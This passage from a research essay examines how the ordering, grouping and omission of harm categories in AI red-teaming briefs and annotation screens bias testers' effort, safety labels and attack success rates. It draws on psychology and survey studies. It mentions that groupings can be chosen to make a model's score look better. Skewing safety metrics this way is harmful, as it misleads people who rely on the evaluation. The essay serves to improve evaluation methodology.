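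Even with a perfect log, it is hard to measure the effect of order if everyone sees the tasks in the same order. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that about 98% of active players completed the introductory task and about 34% the final one. The last task was a scenario with several steps, so it was probably harder, but players may also have been tired or short of time. Nobody can separate these explanations when the same task is always last. Differences in difficulty could also easily hide a modest effect of position. On Crucible, 28% of submissions to the easiest challenge succeeded, compared with 0.03% for the hardest.

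If different testers see different orders, a researcher can compare how they treat the same category in different positions. Suppose 13% of testers open the privacy category first when it is at the top of the list, and 10% do when it is lower down. If the orders were assigned at random and the points and labels stayed the same, the difficulty and familiarity of privacy can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both groups.

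## What happens when categories are split, merged or left out

Shuffling a list can't change how it is divided or what it leaves out. Psychologists have studied the effects of both since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate how likely things are or to divide up money. Many of these effects are larger than those of list order, but they also come from studies outside red-teaming.

### Why won't the car start?

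Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, to show why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with specific faults under each, and a seventh branch called "All Other Problems".

One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted for. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

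Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "other". The researchers later repeated the full tree and one pruned tree with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The table shows the average estimates as percentages:

| Branch | Full tree, 93 students | First pruned tree, 29 students | Second pruned tree, 26 students | Full tree, 13 mechanics | First pruned tree, 16 mechanics |
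|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| "Other" if people had fully allowed for the gaps | – | 46.8 | 61.1 | – | 44.1 |

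Students who saw the first pruned tree assigned 14.0% to "other", but they would have had to assign it 46.8% to be consistent with the full tree. They assigned most of the difference to the branches they could still see. Although nothing about batteries had changed, the battery branch's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but by one measure the mechanics did noticeably better. On the first pruned tree, the missing branches accounted for 39.0 points among students, and "other" gained 6.2 of those points, or 16%. Among mechanics, it gained 15.5 of 38.1, or 41%. These groups of mechanics were tiny, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still didn't adjust completely. An experienced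 red-teamer will probably notice more of what a brief leaves out than a newcomer will, but not all of it.

A more charitable explanation of the students' answers is that they trusted the people who drew the diagram, rather than forgetting the ignition system. The instructions called the listed branches "major deficiencies", so a sensible reader could have concluded that anything absent was minor. Testers with an incomplete brief would neglect the missing harms in either case, but those who forget need reminders, while those who trust the brief need to know how the organiser chose the list and what it leaves out.

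In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If the same happens with harms, a short list could make the whole system look safer, and testers might stop sooner.

In the 1978 paper, people also gave a branch more total importance when it was presented as two branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. This suggests that, in a brief, giving a harm its own heading matters more than giving it a longer description.

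These are all estimates of how often something happens, and a tester's effort also depends on other things, such as severity, ease and pay. But a tester who thinks 14% of the problems fall outside the list has little reason to spend half the session looking for them.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, as against B, is A's share of the total support:

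P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's main assumption is that a broad category usually has less support than its parts have combined when they are listed separately. Suppose "cybercrime" has a support of 3 and "all other harms" has 6. A tester would then judge that 3 out of 9, or 33%, of a chatbot's failures will involve cybercrime. If the organiser replaces "cybercrime" with phishing (2), malware (2) and password theft (1), the total support for these parts is 5, and the judged share rises to 5 out of 11, or 45%. If the organiser instead keeps "cybercrime" and lists the other harms separately, raising their support from 6 to 9, the judged share of cybercrime falls to 3 out of 12, or 25%.

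Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. In their experiments, judged probability went up when they unpacked the event in question and down when they unpacked its alternative. The fault tree results fit the theory well. Students gave 46.8% to a set of causes when the tree named most of them and 14.0% when "other" had to cover them all. *Support Theory* also reports that the effect is larger for probabilities than for frequencies. Students judged frequencies in the fault tree study, so it wasn't an especially favourable case for finding the effect.

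However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's judgments of the parts sometimes added up to too little and sometimes to too much. Support theory can't easily explain such results when there are only two possibilities, because it implies that the two judgments will add up to exactly 100%. Unpacking a harm will therefore usually make it seem more likely, but not always.

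### The pull towards equal shares

The way a list is divided also affects people who can see every option, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed category the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know.

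A simple version of this idea mixes the equal split with the person's own belief:

judged share = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × own belief.

Here n is the number of categories on the list, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to the equal split, from 0 for someone who ignores the list's divisions to 1 for someone who only divides evenly among the categories. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a later paper on reducing partition dependence, uses a similar mixture.

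Suppose a tester thinks bias accounts for 10% of a chatbot's problems, and λ is one half. With a list of eight categories, the tester's judged share for bias is half of 12.5% (an even split across the list) plus half of 10%, or 11.3%. With a list of three categories and the same knowledge, the tester's judged share is half of 33.3% plus half of 10%, or 21.7%.

In an experiment on student aid, people leaned toward giving each category an equal share, even though the task relied little on memory. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked 121 people at an American university to divide an aid budget among families with different incomes. Half saw five income brackets up to $75,000 and one above it, while the others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. Families with incomes up to $75,000 got 94.7% of the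 money in the first version and 49.4% in the second.

The instructions said that people could give 0% or 100% to any bracket. Students who received aid, and so presumably cared about the answer, were affected about as much as the others. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues showed people both versions and had them pick one by the last digit of their student number, so everyone could see that the brackets were arbitrary, but the effect was still clear. A note in a brief saying that its headings are only for convenience may therefore not help much.

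The formula doesn't fit these figures, though. Explaining the difference between the two versions requires a λ of about 0.68, but that would mean people wanted to give 119% of the budget to the poorer families. The formula probably fails because people judged need by comparing the brackets they were shown, and gave the least to the richest one. It can still help predict the direction in which a change of headings will shift effort, but not the size of the shift.

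#### Judgments that shift without changing choices

A small change in wording can change how people divide up the possibilities. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman repeated several experiments from 2003, using 603 American participants. Some people estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. Others estimated the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The first group's average estimate was 31.9%, and the second group's was 26.7%. The gap was wider for a question about whether a candidate would get a job offer, with averages of 59.9% and 47.5%.

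These effects were mostly smaller than in the original study, and one of the questions showed no clear effect. More importantly for red-teaming, the wording didn't change what people chose. Ding and Feldman offered people either $10 for certain or $50 if a named company's shares rose the most that day. About 21% took the gamble with one wording and 24% with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. In the original study, which had far fewer people, the figures were 23% and 11%. A list could change what testers believe about the risks without changing what they test.

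### Money spread over headings

The evidence for an effect on choices is better when people have something to divide. In *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* (2001), Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked university employees to split their retirement savings between two funds. People offered a share fund and a bond fund put 54% of their money in shares. Those offered a share fund and a mixed fund (half shares, half bonds) ended up with 73% in shares, and those offered a bond fund and the mixed fund ended up with 35%. An even split between the two funds would have given 50%, 75% and 25%.

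Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang responded in 2006 with a study of the records of more than half a million savers. The savers typically used three or four funds, regardless of how many their plan offered, and the proportion of share funds on offer had little influence on how much they invested in shares. But they tended to divide their money evenly among the funds they picked. Testers given a long list of risk categories may similarly pick a few and divide their effort evenly among them. If so, which categories they pick would matter more than the length of the list.

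Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *CORPORATE CAPITAL ALLOCATION*, found that companies also divided investment budgets among business units more evenly than their circumstances seemed to justify. Lobbying by divisions may not fully explain this, because experienced managers who divided a budget for an imaginary firm, where nobody could lobby them, also gave different amounts depending on how the firm was split into divisions.

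The closest match to a brief with headings is a charity experiment in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005). People divided an imaginary donation among one international fund and four local ones. On average, the international fund got 21% when all five were in a plain list and 55% when the four local funds were under a single "local" heading. These shares are close to the 20% it would get from an equal split among five funds and the 50% it would get from an equal split between the international fund and the local group.

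#### Replications and the limits of expertise

Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the experiments by Fox and colleagues with 607 people online. Grouping had an effect in all three, but the effect was smaller than in the original experiments in the two for which Li gives comparable effect sizes. The difference between groups fell from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.1 in one, which is still very large, and from 1.3 to 0.4 in the other.

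Fox and colleagues had also reported that grouping had less effect on people with more relevant experience, but Li found no sign of this (p = 0.84). Xing and colleagues also mention a study in which primary care clinicians were less likely to choose aggressive treatments when the options were grouped together than when they were listed separately. Together with the mechanics' results, these findings suggest that expertise helps people notice missing categories more reliably than it protects them from the influence of arbitrary groupings.

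In one of the original experiments, people chose five sweets from three bowls, one of which held two kinds, and seemed to spread their choices over the bowls as well as over the kinds of sweet. Xing and colleagues report that three later attempts, including one that copied the method closely, found no such effect. A heading such as "misuse" carries more meaning than a bowl, so a brief is probably more like the charity list. But testers with firm plans may ignore the headings, just as people who know which sweets they like can ignore the bowls.

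### Choosing one thing at a time

Many testers pick one harm, attack it and then pick another, without ever dividing a budget among categories. An urge to spread effort evenly can't affect a single choice, so it might seem that grouping shouldn't affect what they test.

How a menu groups its items seems to affect which one people choose, according to Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. They asked 299 people to choose one item from each of four menus, with a chance of getting it. Every menu had six items of two kinds, such as three animal charities and three environmental ones. The three items of one kind each had their own line, and the other three were named together on a single line. Participants typed their choice, so an item on the shared line took no more effort to pick.

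People chose items much more often when each had its own line on the menu than when several shared one. For example, they chose an animal charity 85% of the time when the three animal charities were listed separately and 53% of the time when they shared a line. The average difference across the four short menus was 36 percentage points. Moving the shared line from the bottom of the menu to the top did not reliably change this difference.

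Experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues fit the idea that people take the layout as a clue to what others usually choose. Someone who sees three animal charities listed individually may assume that most donors want to give to one. The researchers also considered whether separate lines simply attract more attention. If so, separating unpleasant options should have made people avoid them more, but it didn't.

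A tester could draw a similar conclusion from a brief. If it has five entries on cybersecurity and one that reads "bias, including race, gender, disability and age", the tester would naturally infer that the organiser mostly wants security findings. That may well be right, but it will mislead the tester if the organiser copied the list from elsewhere and had no such preference. If this explanation is correct, stating which harms matter most should weaken the effect, because testers would no longer have to guess.

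The experiments on dividing money may apply more to organisers than to testers. An organiser dividing 90 hours among three headings faces almost the same task as the managers in the study by Bardolet and colleagues, and can easily give each heading 30 hours without much thought. For testers, feedback from early attacks should gradually matter more than the headings, though it may not completely remove the tendency to divide effort evenly. In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, people with a limited number of samples spread them more evenly over the alternatives they were exploring than the best strategy required.

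### Eight harms under three headings

Suppose a brief covers six types of misuse, one type of bias and one type of privacy violation. The organiser can list all eight together or group them under three headings.

| | Bias | Privacy | Each misuse type | All misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort per item on the flat list | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Equal effort per heading | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 33.3% |

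Under the headings, bias gets six times as much effort as any one type of misuse. Neither split is neutral. The flat list gives misuse three-quarters of the effort only because someone divided it into six types, and another author might have chosen two.

The effective number of categories is higher for whichever split matches the categories the organiser counts. Counted over the eight harms, it is 8.0 for the flat list and 4.2 for the headings. Counted over the three headings, it is 1.7 for the flat list and 3.0 for the headings.

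#### Average scores

Grouping also changes a model's score, even if the tests stay the same. Say a model fails 10% of bias tests and 2% of the tests for each of the other seven harms. The average over the eight harms is (10 + 7 × 2) / 8, or 3.0%. The average over the three headings is (2 + 10 + 2) / 3, or 4.7%.

Grouping categories under headings can reverse a comparison between models. A second model that fails 4% of tests in every category scores 4.0% either way, so it looks worse than the first model on the flat list and better under the headings. A developer who wanted a flattering comparison could get one by choosing where to put the headings, without changing any tests.

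Pooling all the attempts instead of averaging the categories doesn't avoid the problem when testers choose what to attack. Suppose testers make 3,600 attempts on the first model, divided evenly among the categories or headings they see. With the flat list, they make 450 attempts at bias and 3,150 at everything else, and find 108 failures. With the headings, they make 1,200 and 2,400, and find 168. The overall attack success rate rises from 3.0% to 4.7% only because the layout of the brief changed.

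The safest remedy is to report each harm's rate separately, with the number of attempts. If readers also need a single figure, the organiser should choose the weights openly, for instance by severity or by how often each situation arises in use. An unweighted average gives more weight to harms that happen to have more entries.

### Do lists stop testers thinking of other harms?

A list could also make unlisted harms harder to think of. Research on memory gives some reason to expect this, but research on brainstorming suggests that category lists help people come up with ideas.

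In 1968, Norman Slamecka asked people to learn lists of words and then recall them. People who were given part of the list as a reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminders. Psychologists call this part-list cueing. One leading explanation is that the reminders disrupt the order in which a person would naturally have recalled the words. Another is that the reminder words keep coming to mind and make the rest harder to recall.

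Category names, however, do help people remember. In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had students learn words that belonged to categories, such as animals or tools. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled many more words than those who didn't. The students without the names had evidently stored more words than they could recall unaided. In 1973, Henry Roediger gave people category names along with some of each category's members, and found that the more members he showed them, the fewer of the others they recalled.

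In a red-teaming brief, a heading such as "computer crime" should bring to mind attacks that testers would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no such heading, and none of them tried to get harmful code. But listing examples under the heading might make it harder for testers to think of others of the same kind. An organiser worried about this could keep the heading and cut the examples, though newcomers may then not know what the heading covers.

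Brainstorming is closer to red-teaming than recalling a list of words is, because it has no fixed set of right answers. In *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming* (1996), Alan Dennis and colleagues gave some groups a whole question and others the same question in parts, one after another. The groups given the parts produced more ideas. Critics of open briefs say testers stay with the first aspect of a problem that occurs to them, and dividing the problem seems to stop people from doing this.

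Examples can also narrow people's ideas. Steven Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher showed in 1993 that people who had seen sample designs for imaginary creatures tended to give their own creatures the same features, such as antennae and tails. Red-teamers who see a sample jailbreak in a brief might likewise write many variations of it. Organisers often include sample prompts to make the task clear, which could explain some of the repetition that researchers find in attack data.

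These results can be partly reconciled because the two effects should apply mainly to different people. Part-list cueing matters when someone already knows many items and has to retrieve them, so it should mostly affect specialists with a large stock of attacks. Category prompts help people who wouldn't have thought of an area, so they should help newcomers most. Their benefit probably also depends on giving people time for each category in turn, and may be smaller when people get ten headings on one page and half an hour for all of them.

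The brainstorming result doesn't show what happens in an area that no prompt names, which is the most important question here. The prompts in such studies together cover the whole problem, so the studies show only that prompts produce more ideas in the areas they name. A list of eight harms could easily double the number of good attacks on those eight while reducing attacks on a ninth, and anyone looking only at the total would see an improvement. The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed judged a dataset's variety by the categories they had inherited, so they would have trouble noticing the loss.

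### What an "other harms" line can do

The usual way to handle gaps is to end the list with "other harms". This entry is easy to add, and it makes clear that testers' work includes harms not on the list. The team in China that stayed within its assigned keywords might have looked further if someone had told them it was part of the job. The entry also gives testers a place to record unexpected failures, which they might otherwise force into an unsuitable category or not report.

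An "other" category is much less effective at getting testers to look for what is missing. The fault tree had one, and a warning that the named branches were probably incomplete, yet on the first tree with branches removed, students gave it less than a third of the share that consistency required. In support theory's terms, "other" is the most tightly packed category on the page, because it names none of the problems it covers and so doesn't bring a missing branch such as the ignition system to mind.

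An organiser also can't judge how complete a list is from the number of reports under "other". The students' figure for "other" did rise as more was missing from the list, but on its own 14% looks like a sign that the list covers nearly everything. If 5% of the failures in a red-team report are "other", the list may be good, or testers may have barely looked beyond it. Knowing how much time they spent looking beyond it would help to tell which.

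The "other" line also creates a problem for averages. Its success rate mixes harms that may have nothing in common, and testers may record an attempt there only once it has worked. If they do, the rate will be close to 100%, and counting "other" as one more category would inflate the overall score. It is better to list those failures individually and leave them out of the average.

A more demanding instruction may work better than an open invitation. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) studied people listing what mattered to them in a decision. They left out many things they would have considered important, but did substantially better when the researchers told them that important items were missing and challenged them to find more. Organising the items by category also helped.

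A brief could replace "other harms" with something like "this list leaves out some serious harms; find three". Some testers will pad their answers with trivial variations to reach three, and somebody will have to sort through them. Asking for the three before testers see the list should make the listed harms less likely to crowd out their own ideas. But testers who haven't seen the list can't know what is missing from it, so many of their suggestions will already be there. An organiser who wants both fresh ideas and real gaps may have to ask once before showing the list and again afterwards.

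## How the layout of category questions changes safety labels

An attack counts as successful only if someone labels the output as harmful. In many exercises, annotators read each conversation and mark the harm categories it falls under. If the order or layout of the categories on their screen leads them to overlook privacy breaches, the attack success rate for privacy will look low however hard testers worked on it.

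The evidence is more direct for annotators than for testers, because researchers have shown annotators the same texts in different screen layouts. The texts were tweets, which are much shorter than most red-team conversations, and the only categories were hate speech and offensive language.

### The same tweets on different screens

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) studied how the structure of a labelling task affects the labels. According to the team's slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), 1,007 people each labelled 20 tweets. The experiment had six conditions, with three versions of the question, each with and without a "don't know" option.

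One version asked people to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, whichever fitted best. Another asked whether the tweet contained hate speech, and asked about offensive language only if the answer was no. A third asked about offensive language first, and about hate speech only if the answer was yes. The label rates in the table come from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The last column is the remainder, which may include some "don't know" answers.

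| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first, second question after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first, second question after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Annotators labeled 7.3 percentage points more tweets as hate speech when that category came first than when it came second. They also left many more tweets without either label in the last version, which is harder to explain by order alone.

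Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 917 people and 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and up to 50 tweets, and collected three sets of labels per tweet for each layout. This time a tweet could have both labels, and the screens with separate questions showed both of them whatever the first answer was.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
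|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, choose all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Labeling hate speech in a separate pass at the start of the task raised the hate speech rate from 26.8% on the single screen to 33.5%.

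Kern and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low rates on the single screen. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them focus on the difference and choose between them. Hate speech was the first box, so an annotator who stopped after one tick would more often have missed offensive language. This is consistent with the figures, since offensive language fell by about 12% and hate speech by about 7% compared with the average for two screens per tweet. But the experiment had no version with the boxes reversed, and the researchers say they should have included one.

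The order of the questions mattered less than whether they appeared on one screen or several. With two screens per tweet, swapping the questions changed the hate speech rate by 1.4 percentage points and the offensive language rate by 0.3. Order mattered more when annotators answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other. They labeled 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. By the second pass, they had already judged up to 50 tweets, so they may have been tired or bored.

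### Models trained on each version

Kern and colleagues also used the labels to train BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They trained it separately on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, repeated the training ten times, and tested the trained models on the other 750. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

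On test labels pooled from all five layouts, balanced accuracy for offensive language ranged from 0.772 for models trained on single-screen labels to 0.802 for models trained on labels from the two-screen layout that asked about offensive language first. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. These differences are modest, and a developer who trained an automated judge on such labels might not notice them, but they would affect every later test that used the judge.

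Models did no better on test labels from the layout they had been trained on than on labels from other layouts. If each layout had led annotators to apply a distinct idea of hate speech, models should have done better on labels from their own layout. The layouts may mostly have added different amounts of noise. Each layout also had only one set of annotators, and a second group using the same layout would have produced somewhat different labels, and so a somewhat different model. It is therefore unclear how much of the variation was due to layout.

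### What the annotator read just before

The order in which annotators see items may also affect their labels. In the 2022 experiment, annotators labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. In its slides, the team describes the result as "some evidence" for order effects and warns that deliberately ordering items may backfire.

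This is awkward for organisers who sort a log by severity to show reviewers the worst conversations first. After an hour of reading bomb-making instructions, a reviewer may let a borderline insult pass. If the effect were as large as it was for the tweets, reviewers would record 33 failures instead of 51 in 100 conversations with borderline insults. The real effect could be smaller, because reviewers may compare conversations about different harms less readily than they compare two hateful tweets.

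A 2024 study by Beck and colleagues found that annotators became less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as they went on. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes the effect as significant but small, and mentions fatigue and learning as possible reasons. Even a small effect could add to the one on testers. If testers work down the brief and reviewers read the log in the same order, both groups will be tired when they reach the last categories, which lowers the number of failures recorded there.

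Shuffling the log separately for each reviewer breaks that link, but the contrast effect remains. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which the paper suggests may partly explain why their scores differed. As with testers, shuffling turns a shared bias into disagreement between reviewers, which averaging can reduce.

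### Ticking boxes and answering yes or no

Survey researchers have compared tick-lists, which ask people to choose all the items that apply, with forced-choice questions, which ask them to answer yes or no to each item. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, made 16 such comparisons in two web surveys and a paper survey, and the formats produced different results in all of them. According to *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, students chose 3.6 options on average from the tick-lists and said yes to 4.5 in the forced-choice questions, a quarter more.

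*Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, by Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, reports that Smyth and colleagues concluded the yes-or-no format is better because it reflects deeper processing. Someone with a tick-list can stop after a few ticks, and nobody can tell whether an empty box means "no", "not sure" or "didn't read it". But some of the extra yeses in the yes-or-no format could come from people who tend to agree with whatever they are asked. A survey of students' experiences usually has no record to check the answers against, so a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate.

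Answers to yes-or-no questions may differ less from tick-list answers when the questions are in a grid than when they appear one at a time. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* puts the difference at 0.05% to 1.6% in three studies of grids, and at 3.1% to 24% in three studies of separate questions. If that is right, a grid of yes-or-no buttons may work much like a tick-list.

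However, MeasuringU's figure of 0.8% for Smyth and colleagues looks too low. Their surveys had ten questions with 128 options in total, or about 13 per question. The averages of 3.6 and 4.5 are presumably per question, since otherwise students would have ticked barely one box for every three questions. A difference of 0.9 options out of 13 is about 7 percentage points, so grids may help more than MeasuringU's comparison suggests.

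### When a yes makes more work

Many surveys use filter questions, where a yes leads to follow-up questions. Someone who says they bought a coat last month may then have to give the price and the shop. Surveys can ask the follow-ups immediately after each filter (the interleafed format) or ask all the filters first (the grouped format). Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, note that in earlier experiments on mental health, people said yes to later filters less often in the interleafed format. They may have learned that a no makes the interview shorter.

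Kreuter and colleagues used mostly non-sensitive topics because people might also have wanted to avoid a sensitive subject. The format still generally had an effect, which increased with the number of filter questions and the difficulty of the follow-ups. Both results fit the idea that people were avoiding work.

However, Kreuter and colleagues found no evidence that grouping the filter questions made the answers to them more accurate, and more follow-up answers were missing when the filters were grouped. In a later telephone survey, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) compared answers with administrative records and found that grouping did improve accuracy (*Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*). They also found that people don't always underreport. Grouping the filters therefore seems to reduce avoidance, but the gain in accuracy is less certain and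 the follow-up answers may be less complete.

Annotators avoiding extra questions could also explain the odd pattern in the 2022 tweet experiment. When answering yes to hate speech ended the task for that tweet, more tweets got the hate speech label than on the single-question screen. When answering no to offensive language ended it, more tweets got no label. In both versions, the answer that let annotators skip the second question became more common. In the 2023 experiment, where annotators saw the second question whatever they answered, swapping the questions within each tweet made little difference. The two experiments used different sets of tweets and different rules for combining labels, so this comparison is only suggestive.

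Better evidence comes from a task in which annotators checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. Beck reports that they corrected fewer labels when marking an error also meant entering the right value. Red-team reviewers face a similar choice if reporting a failure means filling in a form while reporting no failure takes one click.

### A reviewer's screen with twelve harm categories

Suppose a reviewer sorts conversations into twelve harm categories using a tick-list. In one conversation, a chatbot has written a fraudulent letter to a pensioner and included her home address, which is both fraud and a privacy violation. The reviewer may tick fraud and move on. The conversation still counts as a failure, so the overall attack success rate is right, but the rate for privacy is too low, which makes comparisons between categories less reliable.

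Twelve yes-or-no questions would make the reviewer consider privacy, but they would take longer than a tick-list. If reading a conversation takes 60 seconds, a tick-list takes 10, and each yes-or-no question takes 3, then a thousand conversations take 19.4 hours with the tick-list and 26.7 with the questions, or 37% more. If 100 of the conversations are failures and the tick-list produces 120 category labels for them, a 25% increase, as among Smyth's students, would add 30 labels, or one for about every 14 minutes of extra work. The extra time is worthwhile if the organiser wants reliable rates for each category, provided that the additional labels are correct.

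Many of them may not be. If a reviewer wrongly says yes to 1% of the questions about harmless conversations, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%.

About 102 of the 900 harmless conversations would be falsely flagged, roughly as many as there are real failures. A second reader would need to check every yes answer before it counted, which would take about three and a half hours for some 200 flagged conversations.

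The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. Reviewing fifty conversations means giving 600 answers, nearly all of them no, and a reviewer who has stopped paying attention can answer no to every question. A careful reviewer would give the same answers for a harmless conversation, so organisers can't detect inattention from the pattern of answers. They could include a few conversations with known failures to check who is still reading. They could also shuffle the twelve questions.

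A form can save time by first asking a filter question about whether the conversation contains anything harmful and showing the twelve categories only after a yes, but reviewers would soon learn that answering no is much quicker. The same happens if each yes opens a box asking for a severity score and a quotation. Conversations with several harms would then take the most work, so reviewers would be most tempted to leave something out when labeling them.

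Grouping would mean asking for all twelve answers before showing any severity boxes. That should help with the first few conversations, but reviewers would then know that a yes leads to follow-up questions. If they answered the category questions for the whole batch before any follow-ups, the extra work from a yes would come later, but they would have to reread the flagged conversations. A Census Bureau study, *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, found signs that grouping increases the mental burden on people answering a spending survey.

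If the second reviewer, who has to check the yes answers anyway, also did the follow-up work, the first reviewer could answer yes without getting more work and would have much less incentive to answer no. The second reviewer could still save effort by rejecting yes answers, so a rejection should require about as much writing as a confirmation.

### Separating the effect of the screen from real disagreement

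Reviewers also disagree because they have different ideas of what is harmful, and an organiser who changes the layout to make them agree may be hiding a real difference of opinion. The 2026 framework by Chew and colleagues is useful for separating these causes. Besides item difficulty, stable tendencies and situational noise, it allows each annotator to have a personal view of the right label, which may differ from the shared one. Chew and colleagues leave the effects of task design and item order for later work, but layout could be added as another term:

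label = shared truth + personal interpretation + item difficulty + annotator's stable tendencies + layout + situational noise.

A study can separate the layout term from differences between reviewers by having each reviewer use both screens. Suppose one reviewer flags 20% of conversations with a tick-list and another flags 41% with yes-or-no questions. It would be unclear how much of the 21-point gap comes from the screen. If both reviewers use both screens, on randomly chosen halves of the conversations, the first might flag 20% with the tick-list and 26% with the questions, and the second 35% and 41%. The screen then accounts for 6 points of the gap, and the difference between the reviewers accounts for the other 15. The same logic applies to the framework's statistical models, although they add up effects on a log-odds scale rather than in percentage points. A real exercise would need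 many more reviewers and should vary which screen they use first.

The remaining 15 points could reflect different standards or one reviewer's carelessness. To tell these apart, Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained their choices, and judged the labels and explanations again two months later. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error as other pairs when any departure from the consensus counted as an error. But annotators mostly stood by readings that their colleagues didn't share, and ambiguous pairs had lower odds of an error than the others (odds ratio 0.68) when only labels that annotators themselves later rejected were counted.

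Red-team organisers could likewise show reviewers some of their own decisions again after a few weeks. If a reviewer still thinks that a joke about an ethnic group is harmless, the disagreement is probably sincere, and the report should show both views. If the reviewer now calls it hate speech, the first label may have been a slip, or the reviewer may have changed their mind. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) point out that people's judgments are rarely consistent over time. Using the same screen both times would keep the effect of a new layout from being mistaken for a slip or a change of mind.

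The framework's estimates for that dataset are rough. Four annotators are too few to show how much people in general differ. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues called a pair ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Their measure of situational noise is weaker still, because it came from scoring each label in two ways, and a proper measure would need the same person to label the same item in separate sittings.

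No statistical model can show which layout is right if nobody knows the true labels. Kern and colleagues observe that if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, the layout is changing the concept annotators measure, so it makes little sense to call the difference an error. Some red-team failures can be checked against a clear answer, such as whether a chatbot revealed a hidden credit card number. Organisers could use those cases to test which layout helps annotators catch more failures and raise fewer false alarms.

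However, the winning screen may not be the best one for hate speech or bias. Survey research has found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones, so the layout probably matters most in the categories where organisers have no answer key. If they change the screen between two exercises, the new layout could increase recorded hate speech even if the model hasn't changed. Labelling the same sample of conversations with both screens would show how large that shift is.

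## Whether AI testers and AI judges are affected by the list they are given
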